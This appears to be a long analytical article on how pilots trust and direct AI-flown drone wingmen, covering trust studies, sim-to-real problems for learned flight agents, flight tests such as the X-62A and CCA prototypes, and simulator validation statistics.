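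PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes another study, in which experienced fighter pilots monitored four simulated CCA for errors and chose one to strike a ground target. An unreliable drone did not significantly reduce their trust in the reliable ones. If this result holds up, pilots can calibrate their trust in each drone separately. That would be less desirable if all four drones ran the same software, because a fault in one would be a good reason to doubt the others.

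### Does the drone move as the pilot expects?

A very skilled drone can still be hard to fly beside. AlphaDogfight's winning agent attacked head-on at close range, which human pilots avoid in training. A drone wingman that did this without warning would frighten the pilot leading it. Pilots need to predict what a drone will do next as well as whether it will succeed.

Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2024), in *Loyal Wingman Assessment*, borrowed an idea from robots that move among pedestrians. Such robots should follow social norms, for example by keeping a comfortable distance. The three researchers, from Brazilian air force and aeronautics institutes, propose five "social navigation" measures for a drone that accompanies a crewed fighter. Three concern how natural its movement is, and use the average of a squared quantity over the flight:

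Mₙ = (1/T) Σ (dⁿp/dtⁿ)²

Here p is the drone's position and T is the length of the flight. The formula measures velocity when n = 1, acceleration when n = 2, and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, when n = 3. Researchers would compare the results with thresholds based on human pilots of the same type of aircraft. The other two measures concern comfort. They are the smallest distance between the drone and the pilot, and the number of time steps at which the two were too close or on course to collide soon.

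Average squared acceleration can hide the movement that alarms a pilot. A drone that accelerates at 2 g throughout a flight scores the same as one that coasts for three quarters of it and pulls 4 g for the rest. The jerk measure would help to distinguish them. The collision measure can overstate danger, because Dantas and colleagues suggest counting any distance below half a nautical mile as a risk. A drone holding perfect close formation would therefore score badly at every step.

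The measures also describe how human the movement looks, not how predictable it is. A drone could always break left when a missile approaches, in a turn too tight for any person to survive. That wouldn't look human, but its pilot would soon learn to expect it. A more direct test of predictability would be to freeze the simulation and ask the pilot where each drone will be in five seconds.

Dantas and colleagues proposed a study in which military pilots would fly simulated patrols with such a drone and rate how natural and comfortable it felt. They did not report running it, and no later test of the measures on pilots seems to be public. Nobody knows yet whether pilots trust a drone more, or more accurately, when it scores well on these measures.

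### How trust changed during real flights

*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) studied trust during real flights in a light two-seat aeroplane that could fly with or without a pilot aboard. The Canadian company Ribbit had fitted it with software that could taxi, take off, cruise and land. The tests ran from 2021 to 2023 and produced about 200 hours of data. Two test pilots and three engineers later reviewed recordings and estimated their trust at each moment on a scale from 0 to 1.

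They also estimated a threshold, the level of trust they needed to let the software continue. A person takes over when the threshold rises above their trust. For example, a pilot whose trust stays at 0.7 may leave the software alone during taxi, when the threshold is 0.3, but take over during landing, when it is 0.8. The log records a takeover even though the pilot's trust in the software hasn't changed.

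- **Taxi:** the threshold was very low, because the aircraft moved slowly and little could go wrong. Test pilots sometimes took over anyway, since the software accelerated and braked more gently than they liked.
- **Take-off:** the threshold rose with speed, vibration and workload. The pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengages the software. A sudden drop of the nose just after lift-off caused distrust even when it was safe.
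- **Cruise:** trust grew slowly as the software held its course and height more precisely than the pilots could.
- **Landing:** the threshold reached its highest point, then fell once the aircraft had left the runway.

The pilots in the taxi example took over because they were impatient, so disengagements don't always indicate distrust. Pilots also trusted themselves over software that they knew had finer control. In one kind of test, the aircraft had to rock back and forth at increasing speed, and the pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the software was.

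The trust figures are weak evidence. The participants had conducted the flights and rated their trust afterwards, and most of the paper's authors worked for the company that made the software. The participants based their ratings partly on when the pilot had disengaged the software, so the ratings can't serve as independent evidence of why pilots disengage it. The aircraft also wasn't under fire. The study is more useful as a reason to measure trust separately in each phase of a combat mission, because an average over the whole flight would combine the quiet cruise with the landing.

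### Familiarity can raise trust too far

Engineers have good reason to bring pilots in while they are still building the agent. Ribbit's engineers saw their software taxi as designed, but the test pilot found its performance unsatisfactory. SoarTech drew on pilot interviews for its displays, but learned that some pilots wanted less information only by trying the displays. Pilots can also say which mistakes they could forgive and which would make them switch an agent off for good.

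Javorsek argues that car companies built performance and trust together by adding automation one feature at a time, across thousands of vehicles, with a person ready to take over. In 2022, he thought the Air Force was instead trying to jump almost straight to full autonomy with very few aircraft and flight hours. He wanted it to turn crewed squadrons into test fleets so that pilots would encounter each new feature as it arrived.

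But more hours with the agent can make a pilot like B behave more like A. Suppose that, after months of good flights, B accepts 97% of the agent's right proposals instead of 90%, and 70% of the wrong ones instead of 30%. B's reported trust and reliance have both gone up, but B's share of correct decisions has dropped from 86% to under 84%, and B now approves 14 wrong attacks in every 100 proposals instead of 6. This is how pilots become complacent, and it may have been happening to the Bundeswehr pilots who said they trusted their drones and hardly monitored them.

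A run of successes is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. A pilot who has watched an agent fly 50 fights without a serious mistake can be 95% confident only that it makes one in fewer than about 6% of fights. If all 50 took place in clear weather against the same kind of opponent, they are even weaker evidence of how the agent would perform in cloud with jammed sensors.

Early sessions should therefore include planted errors of the kinds the agent is likely to make, with a debriefing that shows the pilot which ones they missed. Researchers should record how often the pilot accepts right and wrong proposals before and after the training, since B's decline would look like progress if they used only a trust questionnaire. They would have to repeat the check whenever the agent changes. The US Air Force plans to buy its CCA software separately from the aircraft, so a pilot could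 spend a year learning how one agent behaves and then have to work with a different one in the same aircraft.

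## Do findings from the simulator hold in flight?

Pilots can learn in a simulator when to trust an agent, but the real aircraft may behave differently from the simulated one. Public flight tests show that agents trained with machine learning can fly a real fighter and that a pilot can direct a drone from the cockpit of another aircraft, but not that a fighter with drones beats one without them. No published flight test appears to have repeated an experiment like MAUVE, so it is unclear whether people miss the same mistakes in flight as they do at a console.

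### Why a trained policy can fail on a real aircraft

A policy learns what works in its simulator, even where the simulator is wrong. If a control movement rolls the simulated jet by 20 degrees but the real one by 30, the policy rolls the real jet too far, corrects, and may then overshoot the other way. In Sun and Tan's simulations, a policy trained on the F-16 won no fights in the F-22 until the control software matched the aircraft. A real aircraft can differ from its simulated model in the same way.

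To simulate an aircraft, engineers have to estimate how it responds. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) describe a neural network that flies a small drone to within three metres of another drone, using one camera and the aircraft's own instruments. To build their simulator, they flew the aircraft three times with a vane that measured its angle to the airflow, then estimated its aerodynamics from the data. To estimate how its mass resists rotation, they treated the fuselage as a box and the wing as a flat plate. They also left out a small term they knew was not exactly zero.

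On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A, one of the CCA prototypes, crashed shortly after take-off without injuring anyone. According to Ryan, in *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*, General Atomics traced the crash to an autopilot calculation involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, and changed the software before flights resumed. The company had designed the autopilot specially for the prototype, its president said in Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. A learned agent that chooses good tactics still depends on software like this to carry them out. The crash isn't evidence against reinforcement learning, though, because neither account describes the autopilot as a learned system.

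Sensors cause different problems. AlphaDogfight gave its agents exact information about their opponents, but a real camera misses things. In the model that van Hamersveld and colleagues used, the chance of detecting the target in a single frame depends on its distance d in metres:

P = 0.05 + 0.95e^(−d/150)

That gives 73% at 50 metres, 40% at 150 metres and 18% at 300 metres. Missed frames also tend to be consecutive, so the policy may have to fly for a while without seeing its target. When the team trained the policy on raw camera measurements, it never learned to intercept reliably, so they had to pass the measurements through a filter that estimates the target's position and movement.

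Processing delay can make a target appear in the wrong direction. If the camera software takes a tenth of a second to find the target while the aircraft turns at 30 degrees a second, the target appears 3 degrees from its true direction. At 100 metres, that is an error of about 5 metres, and this drone has to pass within 3 metres of the target.

A policy can also meet a situation that never came up in training. A neural network produces a command for any input, usually with no indication that the command may be unreliable. Van Hamersveld and colleagues did not model how their drone flies after a stall, when the wing loses much of its lift. Instead, they penalised steep angles to the airflow to teach the policy to avoid stalling. That is sensible, but a gust could still stall the real aircraft, and the policy has not been trained to recover.

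### How engineers reduce the risk

One remedy for an imperfect simulator is domain randomisation, in which engineers change features such as the aircraft's weight, the wind or the sensor delay from one training flight to the next, so the policy can't depend on one exact value. Van Hamersveld and colleagues varied the camera's errors, gaps and delay during training. They also used the same filter, with the same settings, in training and in flight.

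Their drone went on to intercept manoeuvring targets in real flight. In simulation, the network beat two conventional guidance methods under most conditions. The team tested those methods only in simulation, so the results don't show that the network would beat them in the air.

Randomisation covers only the errors that engineers think of. If every training flight has the correct centre of gravity, the policy is never trained on a wrong one. Very wide variation can also hurt performance, because a policy that must handle both a sluggish jet and a nimble one may fly both too cautiously.

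Engineers can find other faults through hardware-in-the-loop testing, which connects the real flight computer to a simulator on the ground. This can reveal a processor that is too slow or a message in the wrong format, but not errors in the aerodynamic model, because the simulator still calculates how the aircraft moves.

Enforcing flight limits offers some protection against the errors that remain. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that repeatedly predicts whether an aircraft could still return to a safe condition, such as level flight, without breaking a limit. As the aircraft nears the point where it couldn't, the software blends the pilot's or agent's command with a recovery manoeuvre. A number λ (lambda) sets the mixture, from 0 for the original command alone to 1 for the recovery manoeuvre alone.

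The team tested this software on the X-62A, a modified F-16, in 14 scenarios over five flights. A human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on g-force, altitude and location, and the software kept the aircraft within all of them. But because the software supervised a person, the flights don't show how well it would work with a learned agent. An earlier paper, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), describes a related filter that supervised an agent trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

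The prediction also depends on a model of the aircraft. Suppose a jet dives at 30 degrees and 250 metres a second towards a minimum altitude, and the model assumes it can curve upwards at 4 g. By that model, the jet needs about 213 metres of height to level out. If the real jet manages only 3 g, it needs about 285 metres, so a recovery started at the last moment the model allows takes it roughly 70 metres below the limit. Engineers can add a margin, but they need flight data to know how large it should be. Flight limits, however accurate, also wouldn't stop an agent from attacking the wrong vehicle.

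The last protection is a safety pilot, who sits in the test aircraft and can switch the agent off. This lets engineers fly software whose behaviour they can't fully verify on the ground. Many of the aircraft standing in for drones in these tests have therefore been ordinary jets with people aboard.

### The Tornado trials, 2006-2007

The British defence company QinetiQ, funded by the Ministry of Defence, tested delegation in flight long before agents trained by machine learning flew fighters. A BAC 1-11, a twin-jet airliner, stood in for a drone, and its crew handled take-off and landing and monitored safety. A computer on board organised the airliner and simulated drones into a team.

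*In-flight demo of multiple unmanned aircraft autonomy system* (2007) announced the earlier trial that January. In that trial, an operator directed the team from a command station designed for a fast jet. QinetiQ then fitted the controls to a Tornado fighter. According to *QinetiQ successfully demonstrates UAV autonomy* (2007), a Royal Air Force test pilot flew the Tornado while commanding the BAC 1-11 and three simulated drones during the middle part of each flight.

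The team carried out a simulated attack on a moving ground target. The drones could organise themselves, look for enemies and aim their weapons, but the Tornado pilot kept the final decision to fire. Weapon release was therefore under management by consent. The weapons existed only in software, so the trial tested how the approval worked but not whether a pilot would approve the right attack in combat.

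Before the flights, the crew rehearsed in a simulator at Bedford that used the same software and hardware as the real aircraft. QinetiQ reported that this saved significant flying time and money. It also claimed that the system greatly reduced the operator's workload, but its announcements give no workload ratings, error counts or comparison with another method.

AVweb's *Five Aircraft, One Pilot* pointed out that no real uncrewed aircraft took part. Three of the four drones were simulated, so they could not run low on fuel, drift off course or lose radio contact unless someone programmed them to. The trials showed that a pilot in a flying fighter could give orders to one real aircraft and three simulated ones. They provide much weaker evidence that one pilot could manage four real drones, and QinetiQ said a great deal of work remained before anyone could use the system in operations.

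### Learned agents in the X-62A

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which had also run AlphaDogfight, made the best-documented move from simulator to fighter. DARPA had planned to fly smaller aircraft first but went straight to the X-62A, a two-seat aircraft that engineers can program to handle like other types. DARPA estimated that skipping the smaller aircraft saved a year or more.

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and DARPA shared the first flights, 12 by AFRL's count, from 1 to 16 December 2022. AFRL's agents fought beyond visual range, while DARPA's flew dogfights. The opponents and weapons existed only in software. Engineers could swap one agent for another in minutes, or revise an agent using flight data and fly it again within hours.

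DARPA said the team had no major problems but did find some differences from the simulated results. It didn't say what the differences were. Publishing them would have shown which of the simulator's predictions failed in flight and by how much.

In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a pilot aboard. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes how the team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes. The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds from meeting, which would have left a safety pilot little time to react.

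The safety pilots never had to switch the agent off during the dogfights. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that the team trained agents to obey rules on collisions, weapons zones and clear lines of fire, and tested them on those rules. These results are good evidence that a learned agent can fly violent manoeuvres near another aircraft without hitting it.

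The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, during which engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. According to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, they updated the software overnight and flew it the next morning. This is an efficient way to improve an agent, but it means the 21 flights tested more than one version of the agent. They are therefore weaker evidence about the final version than 21 flights of that version would be.

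When DefenseScoop published its story, the Pentagon had not told the site who won, and Kohler's account for the Air Force does not name a winner either. In December 2023, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said after a DARPA briefing on crewed against uncrewed combat that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He did not say how many fights there were, or whether he meant simulations, the X-62A flights or both.

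Kendall attributed the wins to the agent's reaction time, which he put at a microsecond. That figure exaggerates the advantage. Lockheed's AlphaDogfight agent chose new control settings every 20 milliseconds, and a real aircraft then needs more time to respond. An agent that reacts in 20 milliseconds would still be about ten times faster than a pilot who needs a few tenths of a second.

Even a published win would have been limited evidence, because the agent did not have to find an enemy that was trying to hide. The flights continued in 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE*.

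### Directing drones from another cockpit

The X-62A agents fought without a commander, but Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works included one in separate tests in late 2024, using jets from the University of Iowa. TWZ's *Skunk Works Tests See AI-Enabled L-29 Jets Fly Mock Air-To-Air Mission* describes a "battle manager" aboard an L-39 jet who used a touchscreen to assign targets to two L-29s. Agents sent commands to the L-29s' autopilots, and the two jets worked together, using simulated sensors and weapons, to defeat two mock enemies.

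TWZ describes the battle manager as riding in the L-39, which suggests that someone else flew it. If so, the test shows that a person in the air could direct two aircraft, but not that one person could do this while flying a fighter.

Michael Atwood of General Atomics has tried using a tablet in a jet and found it "really hard to fly the airplane", let alone use its weapons while thinking about another aircraft. This is one person's impression, but it is a reason to be careful with the reassuring workload results from the Munich simulator, where an autopilot did much of the flying.

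General Atomics' MQ-20 Avenger, an existing jet-powered drone, stood in for CCA in the next tests. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* reported that an F-22 pilot directed one through a mock mission over Nevada in October 2025, in a company-funded flight. The pilot used a tablet, and the aircraft communicated through real datalinks and radios, according to Australian Aviation's *US Air Force demonstrates manned-unmanned teaming capabilities*. In February 2026, The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* reported a later flight from Edwards Air Force Base that added patrols, waypoint changes and simulated engagements.

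In one test, an F-35 pilot commanded an MQ-20 drone for a 3.5-hour flight, but Airforce Technology reports that the F-35 was on the ground. The test used secure links within and beyond line of sight, so it is useful evidence about communications. It can't show how well a pilot manages a drone while also flying, turning hard and watching for enemies.

### The CCA prototypes in flight

The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, and the other prototype, Anduril's YFQ-44A, followed at the end of October. Losey (2025) reported in *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests* that the company emphasised the YFQ-44A's semi-autonomous control on that first flight. In 2026, Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software flew a YFQ-42A for four hours with an operator on the ground, according to Airforce Technology.

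That summer, crewed fighters flew beside both types but did not control them, as D'Urso (2026) explains in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, so photographs of the jets in formation don't show that anyone delegated a task. ExecutiveGov reported the first public demonstration of a fighter pilot directing a CCA prototype, which took place in early October with an F-22 and a YFQ-44A. Before that flight, Anduril tested this kind of control on the ground with software and hardware.

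On 26 October, several CCA prototypes flew together using Hivemind, an agent made by Shield AI. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that they practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. Shield AI did not disclose the number or types of aircraft involved, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*.

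Both types have also fired a real AIM-120 missile at a digital target. The Air Force announced the YFQ-44A's shot on 15 July, and the YFQ-42A's followed in November. Before the first shot, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, crews flew the aircraft with an inert weapon to check its handling, then checked in a simulated environment that it carried out an operator's commands correctly. Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026) describes similar flights before the YFQ-42A's shot.

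These tests concern whether the aircraft can carry and launch a missile. Because the target is digital, they don't show whether the drone or its operator would identify a real one correctly. The Air Force says a human operator always decides whether to release a weapon. It also says the aircraft can carry out the launch sequence autonomously within limits the pilot sets. It hasn't explained how long before launch the operator gave approval.

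The programme is moving ahead while these tests continue. Indian Defense News reports plans to buy more than 150 first-generation aircraft before the end of the decade. The budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $996.5 million to buy aircraft and $1.37 billion for research and development, according to UA.News. Northrop Grumman hopes to win part of the later work with its Talon Blue. Rogoway (2026), in *Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue Collaborative Combat Aircraft Has Flown*, reported the aircraft's first flight in October.

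### What was real in each test

The table separates the real parts of each test from the simulated ones. "Not stated" means the public accounts above omit the detail.

| Test | Aircraft under software control | Enemy | Weapons | Link for orders | Person in command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QinetiQ's first trial, by January 2007 | Real BAC 1-11 with crew, plus simulated drones | Moving ground target; whether real not stated | Simulated | Not stated | At a command station |
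| Tornado trials, 2007 | Real BAC 1-11 with crew, plus three simulated drones | Moving ground target; whether real not stated | Simulated | Between two real aircraft; type not stated | Flying the Tornado |
| X-62A, December 2022 | Real, with safety pilot | Simulated | Simulated | No commander | None; safety pilot aboard |
| X-62A, September 2023 | Real, with safety pilots | Real F-16 with pilot | Not stated | No commander | None; safety pilots aboard |
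| Skunk Works, late 2024 | Two real L-29s | Two mock jets; whether real not stated | Simulated | Between real aircraft; type not stated | Aboard an L-39 |
| F-22 and MQ-20, October 2025 | Real MQ-20 | Mock mission; details not stated | Not stated | Real datalinks and radios | In a flying F-22 |
| F-22 and MQ-20, reported February 2026 | Real MQ-20 | Simulated | Not stated | Not stated | In a flying F-22 |
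| F-35 and MQ-20, 2025-26 | Real MQ-20 | Not stated | Not stated | Real, within and beyond line of sight | In an F-35 on the ground |
| Sidekick, 2026 | Real YFQ-42A | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | On the ground |
| Live fire, July and November 2026 | Real YFQ-44A, then real YFQ-42A | Digital | Real AIM-120 | Not stated | Human operator; position not stated |
| F-22 and YFQ-44A, October 2026 | Real YFQ-44A | Simulated combat tasks | Simulated combat tasks | Between real aircraft; type not stated | In a flying F-22 |
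| Hivemind, October 2026 | Several real CCA prototypes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

No test in the table combines a pilot flying a fighter, several real drones, a real opponent and an attack decision that the pilot could get wrong. Each of the first three appears in the table, but no test includes all three. Combining them makes the pilot's job difficult because an enemy manoeuvre can require the pilot to fly, redirect the drones and check a target within the same few seconds.

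### Flying, directing and fighting better

The public evidence that software can fly these aircraft is strong. Different teams have flown the X-62A and the CCA prototypes with different agents, and safety pilots didn't have to step in during the X-62A's dogfights. The software's reliability is less clear. The YFQ-42A crash shows that a serious fault can get through ground testing, and the public accounts don't give the total flight hours needed to estimate an accident rate.

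The Tornado and F-22 flights are also good evidence that a pilot can direct a drone from another aircraft, at least in a planned demonstration. But the companies and services that ran them mostly announced successes, and haven't published how many orders the pilots gave, how long each order took, or how often the software misinterpreted one. The F-22 pilots each directed one drone, while proposals for CCA have a pilot directing three to eight.

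No public flight result shows that a team of fighters and drones fights better than the fighters would alone. To test that, an air force would have to fly comparable fights with and without the drones and count mistakes as well as kills. Few air forces would pay for enough live flights to do this reliably. If the drones raised the share of fights won from 50% to 70%, researchers would need about 93 fights with the drones and 93 without them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold.

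A cheaper approach would be to record, and preferably publish, the simulator's predictions and then fly a smaller number of the same fights. If a predicted win rate of 70% is correct, 20 independent flights should produce 10 to 18 wins more than 95% of the time. Eight wins would be good evidence that the simulator overestimates the team's chances. Twelve would be less informative, because that result is also consistent with a true rate of 60%. The same flights could test findings about people, such as how long pilots take to notice that a drone has an outdated order.

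The newest test began in December 2026, when the Air Force sent two YFQ-42As and two YFQ-44As to Florida for Emerald Flag, the drones' first large exercise with other forces. UA.News' *US Air Force drones head to first large-scale exercise in Florida* reports that the exercise usually focuses on airborne networks and command systems. Emerald Flag could show whether orders reach the drones when many aircraft share airspace and radio links. It won't show how much the drones helped unless the Air Force flies some of the missions without them.

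## What does a simulation leave out?

Simulations leave out an enemy who is determined to win and trying to kill the pilot, failures too rare to appear in testing, and anything the designers got wrong about the world. Flight tests can correct a simulator's errors about how an aircraft moves, but they don't put the pilot under lethal attack either.

The US military's Joint Simulation Environment (JSE) is a good case for examining these gaps because the Pentagon's test office has written about it in detail. F-35 pilots sit in replica cockpits inside domes that show the view outside. They fight digital air defences and enemy aircraft that other people fly from similar cockpits. Fletcher reported in *Navy F-35 pilots train to wield drones with touchscreen tablets* (January 2026) that F-35 pilots there had commanded several simulated CCA at once.

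The Pentagon built the JSE to complete the F-35's operational testing, which also included flights over test ranges. Its test office reported on both (DOT&E, 2024). The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, obtained a heavily redacted copy of the report. The overall conclusions are blacked out, according to POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions*, but the copy still describes much of what the tests included and omitted.

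### People with nothing to lose

Many of the experiments on delegation used students or a few pilots, in sessions of five to thirty minutes. More funding could allow longer sessions with more pilots, but a simulation still can't reproduce the fear of dying or the knowledge that pressing a button will kill someone.

All the F-35 pilots in the JSE trials had operational experience in the aircraft, and most had used the simulator before. But each trial began after an imaginary refuelling, with the computer setting the fuel to match, whereas a pilot in war might reach the same point after hours in the cockpit. Being shot down also carried no physical danger. The testers described these pilots as "kill-removed", and the pilots were asked in a survey afterwards whether this had happened to them.

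Live exercises add real speed and turns and some danger, but like simulations, they can leave out pressure. DOT&E found that the F-35's trials of close air support, which means attacking enemies near friendly troops, had no changing ground battle, no demands from troops and no time pressure to succeed. Range staff drove moving targets along planned routes. DOT&E rated the effect of these omissions as significant. A pilot deciding whether to approve a drone's attack has little reason to rush if no troops are calling for help.

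The F-35 tests began a useful comparison by having pilots rate their workload on the same seven-point scale after flights over the ranges and after trials in the JSE simulator. For missions to clear the way for other aircraft, there were 72 responses from the ranges and 112 from the simulator. The public copy omits the ratings. They would be hard to interpret anyway, because the simulated missions had more difficult enemies, which could also explain a difference in workload.

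It is also unclear which way real danger would change the results. A frightened pilot might approve an attack sooner to remove a threat, or take longer because fear makes it harder to concentrate. A pilot who knows that people will die might refuse justified attacks. Researchers therefore can't correct a simulator score by subtracting a fixed amount for stress.

Comparisons between two designs are more reliable than absolute scores, but only if stress affects both designs similarly. Suppose pilots in a simulator take 10 seconds to check a target and do equally well under management by consent and under management by exception with a 15-second veto period. If the same check takes 20 seconds in combat, a pilot using management by consent approves or rejects the attack 10 seconds later than in the simulator. Under management by exception, the drone fires before the pilot finishes checking, so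 mistakes that the pilot would have caught go through.

Researchers could measure part of this gap by having the same aircrew do the same task in a simulator and in a live exercise, then comparing response times and missed messages. That would show the effect of flying and physical danger, but not of killing, which no experiment can ethically include. Records of real drone attacks do cover killing, but the conditions are uncontrolled, and investigators often can't establish what the operator could have known.

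### An enemy who gets to choose

Reinforcement learning rewards an agent for whatever beats its training opponents, including exploiting their habits. If a simulated enemy always turns left when fired at, the agent may learn to move to that side before firing, and win nearly every fight. Against an enemy that turns right, the same move could put the agent in a bad position. This is overfitting, which means performing well in training but badly on new cases.

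A test against the same opponent can't reveal the problem. For example, Sun and Tan's published win rates for BVR Sim all came from fights against one fixed, rule-based opponent, so they may not predict how the policy would do against one that fights differently.

Training against varied opponents helps, because a trick that beats only one of them earns less reward. But an agent with a high average win rate can still have a serious weakness, because the average depends on how often the designers used each tactic, and in war the enemy decides that. Suppose an agent wins 98% of its fights against each of nine opponents and 10% against a tenth. If it fights each equally often, its average is about 89%. An enemy who discovers the tenth opponent's tactics can use them in every fight, and the agent will then win only 10%.

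Engineers can train the agent more against the tenth opponent, but that fixes only a weakness they have found. They can also train it against earlier versions of itself, as Lockheed's team did for AlphaDogfight. This can produce tactics that nobody wrote down, but both versions are limited to what the simulator contains. If the simulator has no decoys, radio jamming or fake orders, neither version can learn to use or recognise them.

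A better test would keep some opponents out of training. Human pilots would also try to beat the agent over several sessions, and could study recordings of its earlier fights. The first session would show how well the agent handles a new opponent, and later sessions would show how quickly a person can learn to beat it. Banger may have been adapting to the agent when he lasted longer in his final AlphaDogfight match, but one fight is too little evidence to tell.

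People fly the simulated enemy aircraft in the JSE, which is a strength because they can respond to tactics that no programmer expected. But these pilots were current or former members of the US military, and their tactics followed US intelligence assessments of enemy forces. A real enemy has good reason to do something those assessments don't predict.

Test ranges had a harder time providing an enemy force. The F-35 flew ten valid range trials in which it defended airspace against crewed aircraft. Only one included a fifth-generation opponent, meaning a modern stealth fighter. In six, referees returned "dead" enemy aircraft to the fight because there were too few for the planned force. The most difficult enemy force in the test plan, with four fifth-generation fighters and two older ones, appeared only in the JSE.

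### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose a drone has an unknown probability p of attacking the wrong vehicle in each simulated mission, and the missions are independent of one another. The chance of completing n missions without a wrongful attack is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

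p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, as long as they had more than 30 cases. For a drone that has completed 300 runs without a failure, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero. But a drone with a 1% failure rate would still complete 300 runs without a failure about one time in twenty, so the record can't rule out a rate that high.

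The table shows how quickly the work grows when a person has to take part in every run. The figures are based on half-hour sessions, as in MAUVE.

| Runs without a failure | Upper 95% limit | Time with one person per run |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 15 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 150 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,500 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 15,000 hours |

A 1% error rate is far too high for weapons. An air force that flew 100 such missions a day would attack the wrong vehicle about once a day. If only software takes part, researchers can test for much lower rates. One copy of BVR Sim could run 30,000 ten-minute fights in about two days. Such tests can reveal rare mistakes by the agent, but not rare lapses by the person supervising it.

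The JSE's 64 trials are few by this standard. If a dangerous fault had never appeared in any of them, its true rate could still be almost 5%. Only 11 of the trials were defensive missions against crewed aircraft. For those alone, the limit would be about 24%, calculated with the exact formula because the approximation is poor for so few runs. If the same pilots flew several trials, the trials were not fully independent, and the evidence is even weaker.

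Running a scenario 300 times with the same random numbers gives the same result each time, so the 300 runs count as one. Runs with an older version of the software count only if engineers can show that later changes don't affect the behaviour they tested.

More seriously, the rule covers only the kinds of missions in the sample. Suppose none of the 300 runs included jamming, but the enemy jams the drone's radio in one real mission out of ten. The clean record limits the error rate to about 1% in the other nine. It gives no information about the jammed mission, in which the drone might fail every time. The overall error rate could therefore be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9%. If the enemy noticed this, it would jam more often and the rate would rise further.

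### Verification, validation and accreditation

Before the military relies on a simulation, it has to verify, validate and accredit it. Verification means checking whether the software does what its designers specified. Validation means checking whether the results match the real world closely enough for a particular purpose. Accreditation is an official decision to accept the simulation for that purpose.

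Suppose designers specify that an enemy radar can detect a drone 40 kilometres away. Verification would catch a typing error that changed the figure to 400. Validation might show that the real radar detects the drone at only 25 kilometres in heavy rain. An official might then accredit the simulation for practising orders in clear weather, but not for predicting how many drones would survive an attack in a storm.

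A simulation validated for one purpose isn't automatically valid for another, because validation covers only what somebody compared with reality. Engineers could show that a simulated drone burns fuel at the right rate without checking whether its camera confuses buses with missile launchers. The simulation could then be good enough for planning routes but not for studying how pilots approve attacks.

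These checks can take years. According to DOT&E, the F-35's test plan required 64 trials in the JSE, and the work was well behind schedule by 2019. In 2020, DOT&E expected the simulator to be more than three years late. Its fiscal 2021 annual review, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, attributed further delay to verification and validation and gave no date for the trials. A year later, DOT&E thought even the estimated date of August 2023 was at risk.

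A committee accredited the JSE "with limitations" on 1 September 2023, and the team finished the trials that month. The simulator still had 65 deficiencies against its requirements, some of them in its models of the F-35, the battlefield and enemy forces. DOT&E examined the measures taken to limit the effects of these deficiencies and judged that the testing would be adequate. That judgment is a reasonable basis for using the results, but only for the purpose DOT&E examined.

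DOT&E made the same distinction in its 2024 report, warning that the JSE's accreditation covered a fairly narrow range of threats and conditions and that results could not be reliably extrapolated to more advanced enemies or harder conditions. The accreditation also didn't cover newer F-35 software, so testers couldn't use the JSE for the next two versions they evaluated. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, which covers fiscal 2025, describes plans to accredit the simulator for a later software version in early fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, and to accredit it at a second site in Nevada by the end of that fiscal year.

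In January, F-35 pilots commanded simulated CCA drones in the JSE. The JSE's accreditation for testing the F-35 is not evidence that these drones respond to orders, lose contact or make mistakes as real ones would. The Navy's account, in Southern Maryland News Net's *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft Hone Tactics*, calls the exercise a milestone but gives no error rates. The exercise shows that pilots can use tablets to command several simulated drones, and it may have been good practice. Using it to predict how many mistakes pilots would make with real drones would require a separate validation, and engineers would have to repeat at least part of that work when a supplier changed the agent.

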